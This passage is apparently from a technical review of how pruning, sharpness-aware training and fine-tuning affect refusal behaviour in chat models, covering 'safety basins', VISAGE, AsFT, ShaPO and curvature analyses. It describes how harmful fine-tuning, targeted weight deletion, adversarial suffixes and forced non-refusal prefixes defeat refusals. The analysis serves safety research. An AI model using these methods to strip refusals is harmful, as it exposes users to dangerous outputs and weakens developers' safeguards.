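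SparseGPT calculates its layer errors on general web text, just as Wanda calculates its scores. Its formulas can therefore be exact for those errors and still give no information about refusals.

### A rule for one loss

Consider two weights. The curvatures for the text loss and the refusal loss below are invented, and each cost is ½hw².

| Weight | Value | Curvature, text loss | Cost to text | Curvature, refusal loss | Cost to refusals |
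|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 40 | 5 |

Magnitude pruning removes A because it is smaller. The curvature rule, calculated on text, removes B because this raises the loss on text only a quarter as much as removing A would. But removing B raises the loss on refusals by 5, compared with 0.01 for removing A. Magnitude pruning would have protected refusals here, though only by luck.

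The problem comes from the choice of loss, which a developer can change. If the program adds the two losses together, removing A raises the total by 0.51 and removing B raises it by 5.125, so the rule removes A. Chhabra and Khalili did something similar when they added refusals to Wanda's calibration text, as did Wu and colleagues when they used a Fisher matrix for refusals.

The first assumption is also doubtful for a fine-tuned agent, which may not be at a minimum of the refusal loss. With the slope included, deleting a weight changes the loss by

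−gw + ½hw²

Suppose the refusal loss has a slope of 8 along B. The first term is then −4, so deleting B raises the loss by 1 instead of 5. If the slope is −8, deleting B raises the loss by 9. A positive slope means that B is higher than the best value for refusals, perhaps because fine-tuning raised it, and deleting it partly reverses that. A program that used only the curvature would estimate an increase of 5 in both cases.

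Even on a single task, a loss can be a poor guide to behaviour. Le Cun and colleagues halved the number of weights in an earlier version of their digit reader by removing an entire layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on new ones, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new digits. Similarly, a small rise in the refusal loss might accompany a large change in how often a model refuses, or a large rise might accompany a small change.

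### Do flatter models survive compression better?

A developer can also train the whole model to have lower curvature, instead of looking for weights where curvature is already low. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* why this should help. Under the quadratic formula, the damage from a change near a minimum is proportional to the curvature in the direction of that change, so halving the curvature halves the damage. But sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the average or the largest curvature, depending on how it is run, and this may not lower the curvature in the direction that pruning takes. A pruning method that already avoids weights with high curvature may also gain less from a flatter model.

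Three recent papers provide tests. Watts and colleagues studied fine-tuning and quantization, and Lee and colleagues studied pruning with their method SAFE. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied pruning with SA-SAM, a variant of SAM. Their main experiments measure accuracy, loss or perplexity, and none measures refusals.

| Method | Models | Change to the weights | Control without flatness training |
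|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Image classifiers, LLaMA | Pruning | Image classifiers only |
| SAM in pretraining | OLMo language models | Fine-tuning, 4-bit quantization | Yes |
| SA-SAM | Image classifiers | Pruning | No |

#### SAFE

SAFE gradually moves a network toward sparse weights while training it to be flat:

1. It takes a SAM step and also pulls the weights slightly toward a sparse copy of the network.
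2. At intervals, it updates the copy by keeping the largest weights and zeroing the rest. It also tracks the gap between the network and the copy, and uses this to correct later updates.
3. At the end, it zeroes the weights that the sparsity target requires.

ADMM, the control, follows the same general procedure but takes ordinary gradient steps instead of SAM steps. SAFE found flatter solutions, with a lower maximum Hessian eigenvalue. The largest differences in accuracy came from ResNet-20 networks trained to classify small images when some of the training labels were wrong. The table shows accuracy when half the labels were wrong.

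| Sparsity | ADMM | SAFE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59.2% | 86.5% | 27.3 |
| 80% | 62.7% | 86.6% | 23.9 |
| 90% | 66.6% | 86.5% | 19.9 |
| 95% | 67.1% | 85.2% | 18.1 |

These gaps are large, but they are weak evidence that flatness protects against pruning. If it did, SAFE's advantage should have grown as pruning became heavier, but it shrank. A more likely explanation is that SAM keeps a network from memorising wrong labels, which would help an unpruned network too. The comparison includes no unpruned networks, so it can't separate the two effects.

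With correct labels, the advantage was smaller. On images with moderately strong fog, blur and similar corruptions, SAFE was 0.9 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than ADMM at sparsities from 90% to 99.5%, and the gap did not steadily grow or shrink as sparsity increased.

The pruning schedule can matter more than training for flatness. Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler method that uses SAM while repeatedly deleting the smallest weights. At 98% sparsity, with SAM in both cases, it reached 36.0% accuracy when sparsity rose at a constant rate and 89.2% when it followed a cubic schedule.

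SAFE prunes a language model one transformer block at a time, seeking a flat minimum of the error in each block's output on web text. The SAFE+ version uses Wanda's scores to choose which weights to remove. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text at 50% sparsity.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 6.23 |
| SparseGPT | 6.99 | 9.36 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 9.71 |
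| ALPS | 6.87 | 9.05 |
| SAFE | 6.78 | 9.59 |
| SAFE+ | 6.56 | 8.62 |

SAFE+ had the lowest perplexity on both models, but the comparison doesn't show how much flatness contributed. The closest thing to a control is ALPS, another ADMM-based method, which doesn't train for flatness. Its perplexity was slightly higher than plain SAFE's on LLaMA-2-7B and lower on LLaMA-3-8B. Scoring weights by Wanda's method instead of by size lowered SAFE's perplexity on LLaMA-3-8B by almost one point, so the choice of weights clearly mattered.

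#### Sharpness-aware pretraining

Watts and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of SAM with ordinary training, though they left pruning to future work. They pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million weights with either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimizer. They then fine-tuned each model on new data and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on the kind of text used in pretraining.

After fine-tuning on computer code, a 60-million-weight model trained with AdamW had a loss on its original text about 0.5 higher than before. The increase was 0.1 for the SAM model, which is 80% smaller. Both models learned the code equally well. SAM's advantage also held between models with the same loss before fine-tuning, so it didn't come just from slower training.

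SAM roughly doubles the computation in each training step, so a larger test used it only near the end of training. The test started with OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued training on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual optimizer. Before any further changes, the SAM model scored 42.9 on a set of standard benchmarks and the ordinary one scored 43.2. The table shows how much less the SAM model's score fell after those changes.

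| Later change | Reduction in benchmark loss with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 | 35% |
| 4-bit quantization | 40% |

Watts and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on MusicPile, a music dataset. They list MusicPile among the improvements in their results section, but in their conclusion they report no reduction in forgetting with that dataset.

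They checked their explanation on the 60-million-weight models. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, as the theory requires. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the rise in loss, and it became less accurate when fine-tuning used a higher learning rate. It therefore worked better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

The quantization result may not apply to pruning, because pruning can change a weight much more. Rounding a weight from 0.5 to 0.45 changes it by 0.05, whereas deleting it changes it by 0.5. Under the quadratic formula, the deletion increases the loss 100 times as much, though the formula is less reliable for changes that large. Pruning methods avoid such weights where they can, but at 50% sparsity they have to delete many that aren't close to zero.

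These experiments also flattened the loss only on general text. Testing whether SAM protects refusals would require applying safety training to both OLMo models and then compressing them.

#### SA-SAM

Ueno, Hayashi and Kato noticed that pruning weakens SAM as training goes on. SAM searches for the point with the highest loss at a fixed distance from the current weights, but in a pruned network it can move only the remaining weights. They calculate that the average movement, counting deleted weights as zero, shrinks to about √(1 − s) of its original size, where s is the sparsity, or about 32% at 90% sparsity. SA-SAM compensates by dividing the search distance by √(1 − s), which makes it about 3.2 times as long at that sparsity.

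They pruned image classifiers gradually over 220 passes through the data and tested them on corrupted images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100-C, a set with 100 classes of object, for networks with 90% of their weights removed. The rows are four ways of choosing the weights to delete, and the columns compare SA-SAM with ASAM, the scale-adjusted form of SAM. The intact network scored 44.6%.

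| Score for choosing weights | ASAM | SA-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| HAP, another curvature method | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| AdaSAP, a sharpness-aware method | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| Curvature × size | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Switching to SA-SAM changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points at this sparsity, and by −0.5 to +0.6 points at 80%. The standard deviation between training runs was often about as large. Changing the score from Optimal Brain Damage's to curvature × size raised accuracy by 3.3 points under ASAM. Every network in the table was trained with some form of SAM, so the experiment provides no comparison with ordinary training.

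The best score in the table, from Ueno and colleagues, divides the classic rule's predicted damage, ½hw², by the distance the weight moves, |w|, and so ranks weights by h|w|. The two rules can delete different weights. For a weight of 0.1 with curvature 10 and a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1, the classic scores are 0.05 and 0.125, so the first weight is deleted, while the new scores are 1 and 0.5, so the second is deleted. If ½hw² were an accurate estimate of the damage, dividing by |w| should make the choice worse. It may help at 90% sparsity because the quadratic formula no longer holds over such large changes, or because the program estimates curvature from a single batch of images.

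### Changing sharpness without changing the model

Sharpness can also change while a network's output stays the same. In many common networks, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 3 and dividing the weights out of it by 3 does not change the output at all. The same rescaling works on the value and output matrices in a language model's attention, because the network multiplies them together. Watts and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues, and Ueno and colleagues give it as their reason for using ASAM.

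In the earlier example with the loss (ab − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) give the same output, but the loss is much sharper at the second. Deleting either weight makes the product zero and raises the loss to 1 at both settings, so pruning does no more damage at the sharper one.

The curvature rule correctly rates the two weights as equally important. At (3, 1/3), the curvature is 2/9 along a and 18 along b, so the predicted increase in loss is ½ × 2/9 × 9 = 1 for deleting a and ½ × 18 × 1/9 = 1 for deleting b. In general, multiplying a weight by c divides its curvature by c², and the two changes cancel in hw². The estimated increase in loss from pruning a weight can therefore be meaningful even where the sharpness of the whole model is not. Magnitude pruning would delete b first because it is smaller, even though both weights are equally important.

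By contrast, random noise of a fixed size affects the two settings differently. Adding 0.05 to b changes the output by 0.05 at (1, 1) and by 0.15 at (3, 1/3), so the sharper setting is more fragile to this noise. A model can therefore become more robust to fixed-size noise without becoming any easier to prune, which is another reason to be careful about using one test in place of the other.

### Easy to compress, easier to attack

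A model that can be pruned with little loss can still be easier to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks whose weights concentrate in a few neurons or a few singular directions. Such networks are easy to compress because the other neurons or directions contribute little. But the concentration creates a few directions in which a small change to the input has a large effect, which an attacker can look for.

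A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has the same sum of squared entries, 100, as a matrix with one singular value of 10 and the rest zero. Low-rank truncation can reduce the second matrix to a single rank-one component without any error. However, the second matrix can make a change in its input ten times as large, while the first never enlarges one.

Barsbey and colleagues made image classifiers more compressible in several ways, including penalties during training and low-rank matrices, and then attacked them with small changes to the images. In fully connected networks, robustness fell as compressibility rose, even when the overall size of the weights was held fixed. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and in networks trained on adversarial images. Fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to be more compressible was enough to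 make it less robust.

They also tested pruning directly by deleting filters from two adversarially trained networks, one of which was also trained to be compressible. The compressible network kept much more of its accuracy as pruning increased, on both clean and attacked images. But it never did better, at any level of pruning, than the ordinary network did before pruning. Training it to be compressible had already lowered its accuracy before any filters were deleted.

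This doesn't contradict the results for SAFE, which made pruned networks more robust to adversarial images at some sparsities. At 90% sparsity, SAFE's accuracy on these images was 56.4%, compared with 49.8% for ADMM, but there was no difference at 98%. Lee and colleagues compared networks with equal sparsity and deleted individual weights, whereas Barsbey and colleagues' main results concern whole neurons and low-rank structure. Their main experiments also don't measure how sharp the loss is in weight space, so they don't show that flat models are easier to attack.

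The attacks alter pixels, and Barsbey and colleagues didn't test refusals or jailbreaks. A language model could have the same weakness if a few directions in its activations respond strongly to an adversarial suffix. Chhabra and Khalili's pruned models did become more vulnerable to suffixes while still refusing plain requests. But Wanda deletes scattered weights, and nobody appears to have checked whether a few strongly responding directions were the cause.

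## Safety basins: random and worst-case changes to the weights

Curvature predicts how small changes in the weights affect a loss. A more direct test is to change the weights by a chosen amount, give the model harmful requests and count how many it still refuses. Such experiments show that chat models tolerate quite large random changes but can stop refusing after a tiny change in a harmful direction. Pruning is neither random nor designed to do harm, so these results alone don't establish how it affects refusals.

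### Random changes and the VISAGE score

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested chat versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with seven or eight billion weights. The test works as follows:

1. A program draws a random number for every weight. Together, these numbers form a direction in weight space.
2. It rescales the direction one layer at a time, until the part in each layer is as long as the layer's own weights. (The length is the square root of the sum of squares.)
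3. It adds α times this direction to the model. At α = 0.1, the change is a tenth as long as the weights.
4. It gives the changed model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and calculates the ASR from refusal phrases.

For small changes, the ASR stayed close to its original level, but beyond a certain point it rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. They found the same shape when they used a safety classifier as the grader and when they tested a second set of harmful requests. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 than in the smaller LLaMA-2.

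Some of the jump comes from gibberish, which LLaMA-2 wrote at α = 0.5 and −0.5. But the model could also stop refusing before it lost other abilities. At −0.25, it solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but began a guide to creating computer viruses. At +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but called the arithmetic problem unclear.

The VISAGE score summarises such a plot in one number:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR), for α spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5

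Peng and colleagues average the score over three random directions. As printed, the formula leaves out every point where the ASR is 100. Suppose a model has an ASR of 0 for α between −0.1 and 0.1, and of 100 everywhere else. Its score would be 20 if averaged over all points, but is 100 with those points left out. Doubling the basin's width would raise the first figure to 40 and leave the second at 100. The score therefore mostly measures how deep the basin is, and Peng and colleagues suggest measuring width separately in future work.

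They propose VISAGE as a way to predict how much fine-tuning will damage a model, but they fine-tuned only two models to check it.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score was safer each time, though by four points at most. With only two models, a random score would rank them correctly half the time. The ASR before fine-tuning also ranks them the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that VISAGE adds anything to an ordinary safety test.

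The score depends on more than the weights. Removing the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) cut an older Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8. Vicuna's score is 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another.

### Most directions are flat, but some are very steep

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the test to knowledge, maths and coding, and compared random directions with harmful ones. With random noise, they found a basin for each ability. Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly had one, and the basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B.

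Peng and colleagues had seen ability decline gradually, without a basin. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. The probability of the right answer changes smoothly, but a test that marks answers right or wrong shows no change until an answer flips. They argue that basins are more than an effect of this scoring, because Qwen still refused under noise even though the wording of its refusals changed. However, all six refusals they print start with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". The noise may have been too weak to change the first few tokens, and the prefix experiments of Hahm and colleagues showed that refusals depend heavily on those tokens.

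To find a worst-case direction, Chen and colleagues searched for the change of a given length that raised the loss most. Every model they plotted lost all the tested abilities at the smallest step shown. The abilities could disappear at even smaller steps, which they didn't plot.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and extended the line from the original model through each of them:

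- **Official long-context version.** Safety held about as well as in a random direction.
- **One pass over Alpaca's harmless instructions.** The basin was narrower and its sides were steeper.
- **Ten steps on harmful AdvBench answers.** Safety collapsed quickly, but maths, coding and general knowledge did not.

They conclude that harmful fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction close to the worst case. That is true only for safety, because their worst-case directions destroyed every ability, while harmful fine-tuning left the other abilities intact. They also don't report the angle between the fine-tuning direction and the worst-case direction.

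The distance fine-tuning moves the weights is a poor predictor of the damage to safety. A harmful fine-tuning run moved them by only 0.071, while two runs on Alpaca moved them by 0.25 and 3.14, and the official long-context version is 152 from the original. Chen and colleagues put the radius of the random basin at about 251, so a fine-tuned model can be well inside that radius and still be unsafe.

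### What the bound on damage assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any fine-tuning can lower a score. The proof uses randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers developed to certify image classifiers. Let p(θ) be the average score, from 0 to 1, of a model with weights θ after someone adds random noise of typical size σ to every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, a distance D, then

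p(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ₀)) − D/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The theorem makes no assumption about the training data or the direction of the weight change, so it covers both harmful fine-tuning and pruning. It assumes that the score has a fixed minimum and maximum, and it is useful only if the original model scores well with noise added to its weights. It guarantees only the average score of the noised model, so it doesn't apply to fine-tuned weights deployed without noise.

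The theorem also covers only tiny distances. With σ = 0.003, the value Chen and colleagues use for Qwen, and a noised original that is safe 90% of the time, it guarantees a score of at least 61% after a move of 0.003 but only 2% after a move of 0.01. They give 0.01 as the guaranteed distance, but the score is certain to stay above one half at that distance only if the noised original is safe at least 99.96% of the time. All the fine-tuned models they measured were more than 0.01 from the original, and deleting a single weight of 0.02 moves a model by 0.02.

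### A narrow basin?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that the basin extends further in some directions than in others. They subtract the weights of a base model from those of its chat version, as SafeLoRA does, and call the result the alignment direction. They measure how far a model's weights can move in this direction, and in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before the model becomes unsafe.

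| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement in the alignment direction. But the measure takes the largest safe distance on either side, even though one side leads away from the base model, which has no safety training, and the other leads straight back to it.

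Yang, Zhang and colleagues go further and treat everything perpendicular to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. As evidence, they report that harmful updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Those are angles of 89.96 and 89.51 degrees, so both are almost exactly perpendicular to it, as nearly every direction is in a space with billions of dimensions. If perpendicular movement were dangerous in itself, random changes would destroy safety quickly, and Peng and colleagues found that they don't. The measurements support the narrower claim that safety falls quickly along the particular directions of harmful fine-tuning.

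Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

loss = task loss + λ × (squared length of the update's perpendicular part)

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, using 1,000 examples per task, a tenth of them harmful. A classifier judged whether the answers to new harmful requests were unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.5% | 63.1% |
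| SafeLoRA | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| AsFT | 6.9% | 65.6% |

This is a substantial gain, and AsFT also had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers across four model families, at 7.6% compared with 12.2% for SafeLoRA. There was less room to improve when the data contained no harmful examples. In a news-sorting task with such clean data, 2.4% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% after AsFT.

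AsFT may work by keeping the model close to where it started, rather than through the direction it uses. Its projection formula is the same as SafeLoRA's, and for an invertible square matrix that formula would give no perpendicular part and so no penalty. If the program instead used something like SafeLoRA's faster formula, nearly all of each update would count as perpendicular, so AsFT would penalise almost any change to the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried penalising movement along the alignment direction, and the rate of unsafe answers remained high. But that penalty would be close to zero under the faster formula, so the result fits both explanations. Penalising the length of the whole update would help to tell them apart.

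### Pruning as a direction

Pruning also moves a model through weight space. If m is 1 for each weight the program deletes and 0 for the rest, the displacement is

Δθ = −m × θ (multiplied weight by weight)

The choice of which weights to delete determines both the direction and the distance that pruning moves the model in weight space. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights, which adds a second displacement.

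Pruning always shrinks the weights, so the displacement it causes isn't random. A random displacement would be almost perpendicular to the weight vector θ, whereas the cosine similarity between the pruning displacement and −θ is exactly a, the length of the vector of deleted weights divided by the length of θ. Pruning isn't normally a worst case either, since Wanda and SparseGPT are designed to limit the damage to a layer's output. The attack of Wei and colleagues, which deletes the weights that matter most for refusals, is much closer to a worst case.

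The share a is comparable to α in Peng and colleagues' tests, because they scaled each change to the length of a layer's weights. Deleting a random share s of the weights gives a displacement of about √s. Deleting the smallest half gives about 0.27 if the weights follow a bell curve. Wanda's displacement at the same sparsity is at least this long, because deleting the smallest weights gives the shortest displacement for a given number of deletions. The table combines these estimates with results from earlier experiments.

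| Pruning | Estimated length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% | 0.32 | LLaMA-2 refused noticeably less |
| Random, 30% | 0.55 | Three models lost their language ability |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.27 | Attacks on LLaMA-2 with plain requests rose from 16% to 60% |
| Wanda, 50% | At least 0.27 | The same attacks rose from 16% to 17% |

The second row fits what Peng and colleagues found, that models break down beyond about 0.5. The last two rows show that distance alone doesn't determine the damage. Wanda moved LLaMA-2 at least as far as magnitude pruning did, yet barely affected its refusals of plain requests. Some of the attacks after magnitude pruning may have produced gibberish, but even then the two directions would have done different amounts of damage at a similar distance.

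Nobody appears to have plotted safety along the path from the original weights to the pruned ones. The closest result comes from Hasan and colleagues, whose suffix attacks on LLaMA-2 didn't become steadily more or less successful between 10% and 40% sparsity. With only ten trials at each level, the variation could reflect a basin with an uneven floor or just chance. Each sparsity level is also a separate endpoint, so the tests don't show what happens between them.

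A direct test would fade the chosen weights out gradually:

θ(t) = θ − t × (m × θ), for t from 0 to 1

At t = 0 the model is intact, at t = 0.5 the chosen weights are half their original size, and at t = 1 they are zero. Researchers could count refusals, completions and failures on harmful and harmless requests at perhaps ten values of t. They could also measure the loss on a fixed set of refusals, which would show whether the loss rises smoothly before the model's behaviour changes suddenly.

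Pruning would need to be compared with two other changes that move the weights the same distance. The first would be a random change, scaled to match pruning in each layer, to test whether pruning weakens safety less than random noise does. The second would change the same weights as pruning by the same amounts but with random signs, so about half would double instead of becoming zero. This would test whether pruning's effect on safety depends on shrinking the weights or only on which weights change.

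Each model on the path would also need to be tested with jailbreaks optimised against that model. Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights defeated many prompts that other researchers had optimised against the unchanged LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, although they had only four working prompts for LLaMA-2. A lightly pruned model could resist old jailbreaks for the same reason, and an attacker could then optimise new ones against it.

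Deleting a whole adapter moves the fine-tuned model in a straight line back to the original. Peng and colleagues plotted a similar region for LLaMA-2 and two versions fine-tuned on harmful data, one with added safety examples and one without. The version without safety examples left the basin. Methods such as S3LoRA delete the adapter on only some matrices, which moves the model off the straight line, so even a complete plot of the line wouldn't show whether the result is safe.

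### Does widening the basin help?

If a wider basin protects refusals, training for one should make a model harder to damage. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, tried to flatten only the directions that matter for safety. Their method, ShaPO, combines preference training with a restricted form of SAM:

1. It trains a linear probe to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.
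2. It ranks the neurons by how closely the vector each one writes into the network lines up with the probe, and selects the top 1%.
3. At intervals during training, it takes a SAM step on the preference loss, but moves only those neurons' weights when it looks for the worst nearby point.

Some evidence supports this way of selecting neurons. Changing the selected neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss, far more than changing the same number of random neurons. But when Yang, Tao and colleagues varied only which weights they flattened, the effect on safety was small. The table shows unsafe answers from LLaMA-3-8B according to two automatic judges.

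| Weights flattened | Familiar requests, judge 1 | Judge 2 | Other benchmarks, judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-related neurons | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

On other benchmarks, selective flattening lowered the rate by 2.5 to 2.8 points compared with no flattening, but by only 0.5 to 1.0 points compared with flattening everything. On requests like those in training, flattening everything worked better.

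ShaPO's headline results look much stronger, averaging 1.4% unsafe answers on the other benchmarks against 22.9% for DPO. Most of this difference probably comes from Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for unreliable preference data. Dr.DPO reached 2.1% without ShaPO, and the version of ShaPO built on plain DPO did much worse than the headline results. The experiments also test new requests and mislabelled training data, but not whether the flatter model keeps its refusals after fine-tuning or pruning.

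Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, started from models that fine-tuning had already damaged. Their update raises the loss on harmful answers while trying to preserve the loss on useful ones:

Δθ = H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text, and H is the Hessian (the curvature) of the loss on useful text. Dividing g by the curvature makes the program take longer steps in directions where useful behaviour is less sensitive to changes in the weights. If g is 1 in two directions and the curvatures are 100 and 1, the steps are 0.01 and 1. In practice, the program works only on the LoRA adapter and approximates H.

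The repair worked well on ordinary harmful requests. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of general instructions, had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 24.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The repair lowered these rates to 3.0% and 1.5%, and both models scored higher on maths afterwards.

It also seems to have improved the basin. Qwen's VISAGE score rose from 21.1 to 56.1, while the best competing method reached 32.1. Some of that rise is automatic, because a model that gives fewer harmful answers at the centre of the plot also has a higher average score. But the rate of harmful answers at the centre fell by only about 23 points while the score rose by 35, so safety must also have improved further from the centre. Bach and colleagues don't give Qwen's score before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the original basin was restored.

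The repaired model had a larger basin but was still vulnerable to a simple attack. When Bach and colleagues forced Llama's response to begin with four tokens that weren't a refusal, 63.0% of attacks succeeded after the repair, compared with 78.4% before it and 47.4% for the original model. This attack doesn't change the weights, so testing the model by adding random noise to them provides little evidence of this vulnerability.

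The most direct evidence on widening comes from Chen and colleagues, though it concerns general text, not refusals. Their method, GO, adds random noise to the weights at every training step. They used it to pretrain a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and compared it with AdamW, SAM and continuous dropout, which adds noise to activations. The table shows the loss on the original kind of text at the largest change they list.

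| Pretraining | Unchanged | After random noise | After fine-tuning on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 7.64 |
| SAM, stronger setting | 3.08 | 5.01 | 5.88 |
| Continuous dropout, stronger setting | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.47 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 4.57 |

GO did best in both tests, so a wider basin can come with less forgetting. But continuous dropout resisted noise almost as well as GO and then forgot nearly as much as AdamW. This is a clear exception to the strict correspondence that Chen and colleagues claim.

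The random noise was also 100 times as long as the fine-tuning displacement, going by the units in the table's headings, yet fine-tuning did at least as much damage. This undermines the paper's idea that harmless fine-tuning should hurt a model no more than random noise does. Noise can help compare training methods, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the damage from a deliberate change of the same length, and there is no obvious reason why it should for pruning.

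### Flat and wrong

The loss can also be flat around a bad model. Walter et al. (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, often lie in large flat regions where the network is confident and wrong. They prove that flatness limits how much the loss can change, but only near the input. For the network to stay robust further away, the loss has to curve sharply as inputs move away from realistic data.

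Confidence explains much of this. If a classifier with two options gives one of them probability p, the curvature of its loss with respect to its score is p(1 − p), whichever option is correct. The curvature is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it is equally low whether the model is 99% sure of the right answer or the wrong one.

DPO's loss behaves in the same way, which makes ShaPO's curvature results harder to interpret. Yang, Tao and colleagues report that the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 15.0 with DPO to 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO, as safety improved. Dr.DPO doesn't train for flatness, so at least the first drop may have occurred only because the model became more confident in its preferences. Better safety training could therefore have lowered the curvature, rather than the other way round.

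Flatness around a fine-tuned agent is reassuring only if the agent refuses harmful tasks in the first place, because an agent that confidently carries them out could also be in a flat region. In the plots of Peng and colleagues, the surface is level both at the bottom of the basin and outside it, where nearly every attack succeeds. The loss used to measure flatness also matters. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that, for image classifiers, flatness of the loss on ordinary images can't be expected to track robustness, and measured flatness on attacked images instead. For a chat model, the equivalent would be to include jailbreaks in the refusal loss.

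Chen and colleagues accept that flatness protects a model only against small changes to its weights, but they argue that this is enough for fine-tuning, because learning a new task barely changes a large model's weights. That argument doesn't extend to pruning half of the weights. Even deleting only the smallest half changes the weight vector by roughly a quarter of its length.

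## How sharp is the loss around refusal? Two studies from 2026

Most experiments on flatness measure the loss on general text or images. Two studies from 2026, neither of which pruned a model, instead measured the curvature of the loss on refusals, and they seem to disagree about how sharp it is. In February, Springer and colleagues argued that refusals depend on a few sharp directions in weight space and that the path of fine-tuning curves toward them. In September, Guo, Chen and colleagues reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training makes the loss on refusals much flatter, but that training on 100 harmless examples can still destroy most refusals.

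### How harmless training could curve toward refusals

Springer and colleagues start from a puzzle. If the Fisher matrix for refusals has only a few large eigenvalues, harmless training should mostly miss the directions that matter, but in practice it often does a lot of damage. They propose that the path of training bends, and they set out three conditions under which this would harm refusals:

- **Concentration.** Nearly all the curvature lies in a small number of directions, called sensitive directions here.
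- **A safe start.** The gradient of the fine-tuning loss, g, initially has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- **Bending.** As the weights move, g changes, and the change does have a component in the sensitive directions. Weighted by the square root of the curvature there, this component has a size of at least γ.

Damage then grows with the fourth power of training time, for these reasons:

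1. Training moves the weights along −g. Write H for the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, which gives the rate at which g changes. After a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately −tg + ½t²Hg.
2. The term −tg almost misses the sensitive directions because the start is safe. The term ½t²Hg doesn't, because of the bending, so the weighted movement in those directions is at least about ½γt².
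3. Damage is half the square of that movement, which gives at least about γ²t⁴/8.

Time here is measured in an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. In plain gradient descent, it corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose refusals depend only on y, the damage to them is 50y², and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. Both weights start at zero, where the loss has no slope along y, so only x moves at first. As x grows, the loss begins to slope along y, and y reaches about t²/2 after training time t. The damage is therefore about 12.5t⁴, so doubling the time from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the damage by 16, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

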